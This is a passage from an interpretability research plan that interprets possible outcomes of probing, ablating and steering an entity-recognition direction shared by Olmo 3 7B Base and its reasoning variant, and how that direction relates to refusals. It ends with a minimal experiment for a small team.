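**Everything replicates.** The frozen probe is within 0.01 of the native one, ablation reduces refusals by well over 10 points, and Base's direction has 93% of the native direction's steering effect. Base and Think therefore share a signal at the same site, and it affects refusals in both.

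However, the results don't support the original claim that the signal *controls* the choice. After ablation, Think still declines 36% of questions about invented people, so most of its refusals don't depend on this direction at this token. Copies of the signal at other tokens or a separate mechanism could be causing them. The study also doesn't show which components write and read the signal, or whether a second training run would preserve it. The researchers could test whether the result extends beyond people with UnknownBench, which *Stick to What You Know* used to test refusals. One part of it has 4,144 questions on real and invented concepts.

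**A map is needed.** Base's frozen probe does no better than the text classifier, but a native probe works at the same site, and so does Base's probe after mapping. The mapped direction also changes refusals almost as much as the native one. This means the signal was rotated but kept its role. Someone using Base's probe to monitor Think would have to map or refit it first.

If noise were equal in all directions, an AUROC of 0.61 would imply a rotation of about 77 degrees. Heidari and colleagues measured a much smaller rotation, 44 degrees, for evaluation awareness between the 7B Base and its SFT checkpoint, so uneven noise may explain part of the drop. Testing Think SFT would show whether the change had already happened by that checkpoint. It would still be uncertain whether Think inherited Base's signal or learned a similar one that the map can match to it.

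**Answers don't change.** Both probes work, yet Think declines only 6% of questions about invented people and invents answers to most of the rest. The ablation is weak evidence here because it could lower refusals by at most 6 points. Steering known people towards "unknown" could have raised refusals by much more, but even the native direction added only 3 points, fewer than the best random direction. The verdict is a probable readout change.

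This outcome is realistic. Brzezinka found that models from the Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM families never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each, although probes separated real from invented names with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. Olmo's earlier checkpoints could show when the signal stopped causing refusals.

The signal might still affect Think's answers through later tokens, so the next step is to steer those as well. The run with an empty reasoning section could show whether writing out the reasoning stops steering from working. Itai and colleagues found that steering Qwen3 4B had almost the same effects with and without reasoning (the average correlation for refusal rates was 0.94), which gives some reason to doubt this explanation.

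### The minimum for a smaller team

A team with one GPU could compare only Base and Think, using players and the plain prompt. Itai and colleagues computed effective directions from 64 pairs, so that number should be enough here too. Another 64 should be enough for choosing the layer and checking the set-up. With the margin widened to 0.05, the equivalence test needs about 175 test pairs for an 80% chance of passing.

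The team should run the frozen and native probes and the text classifier. It should also ablate Base's direction, the native direction and a set of random directions. The team needs the native ablation to interpret a failure of Base's direction. If Think rarely declines, the team should steer known players towards "unknown" instead of running the ablations.

If the probes and ablations succeed, the team can claim that a direction from Olmo 3 7B Base separates known from invented players in Think, and that with this prompt, some of Think's refusals depend on that direction at the end of the name. If the team runs only the probes, it can claim only the separation. Either way, the team can't say which training stage preserved or changed the mechanism, or whether other reasoning models have it.
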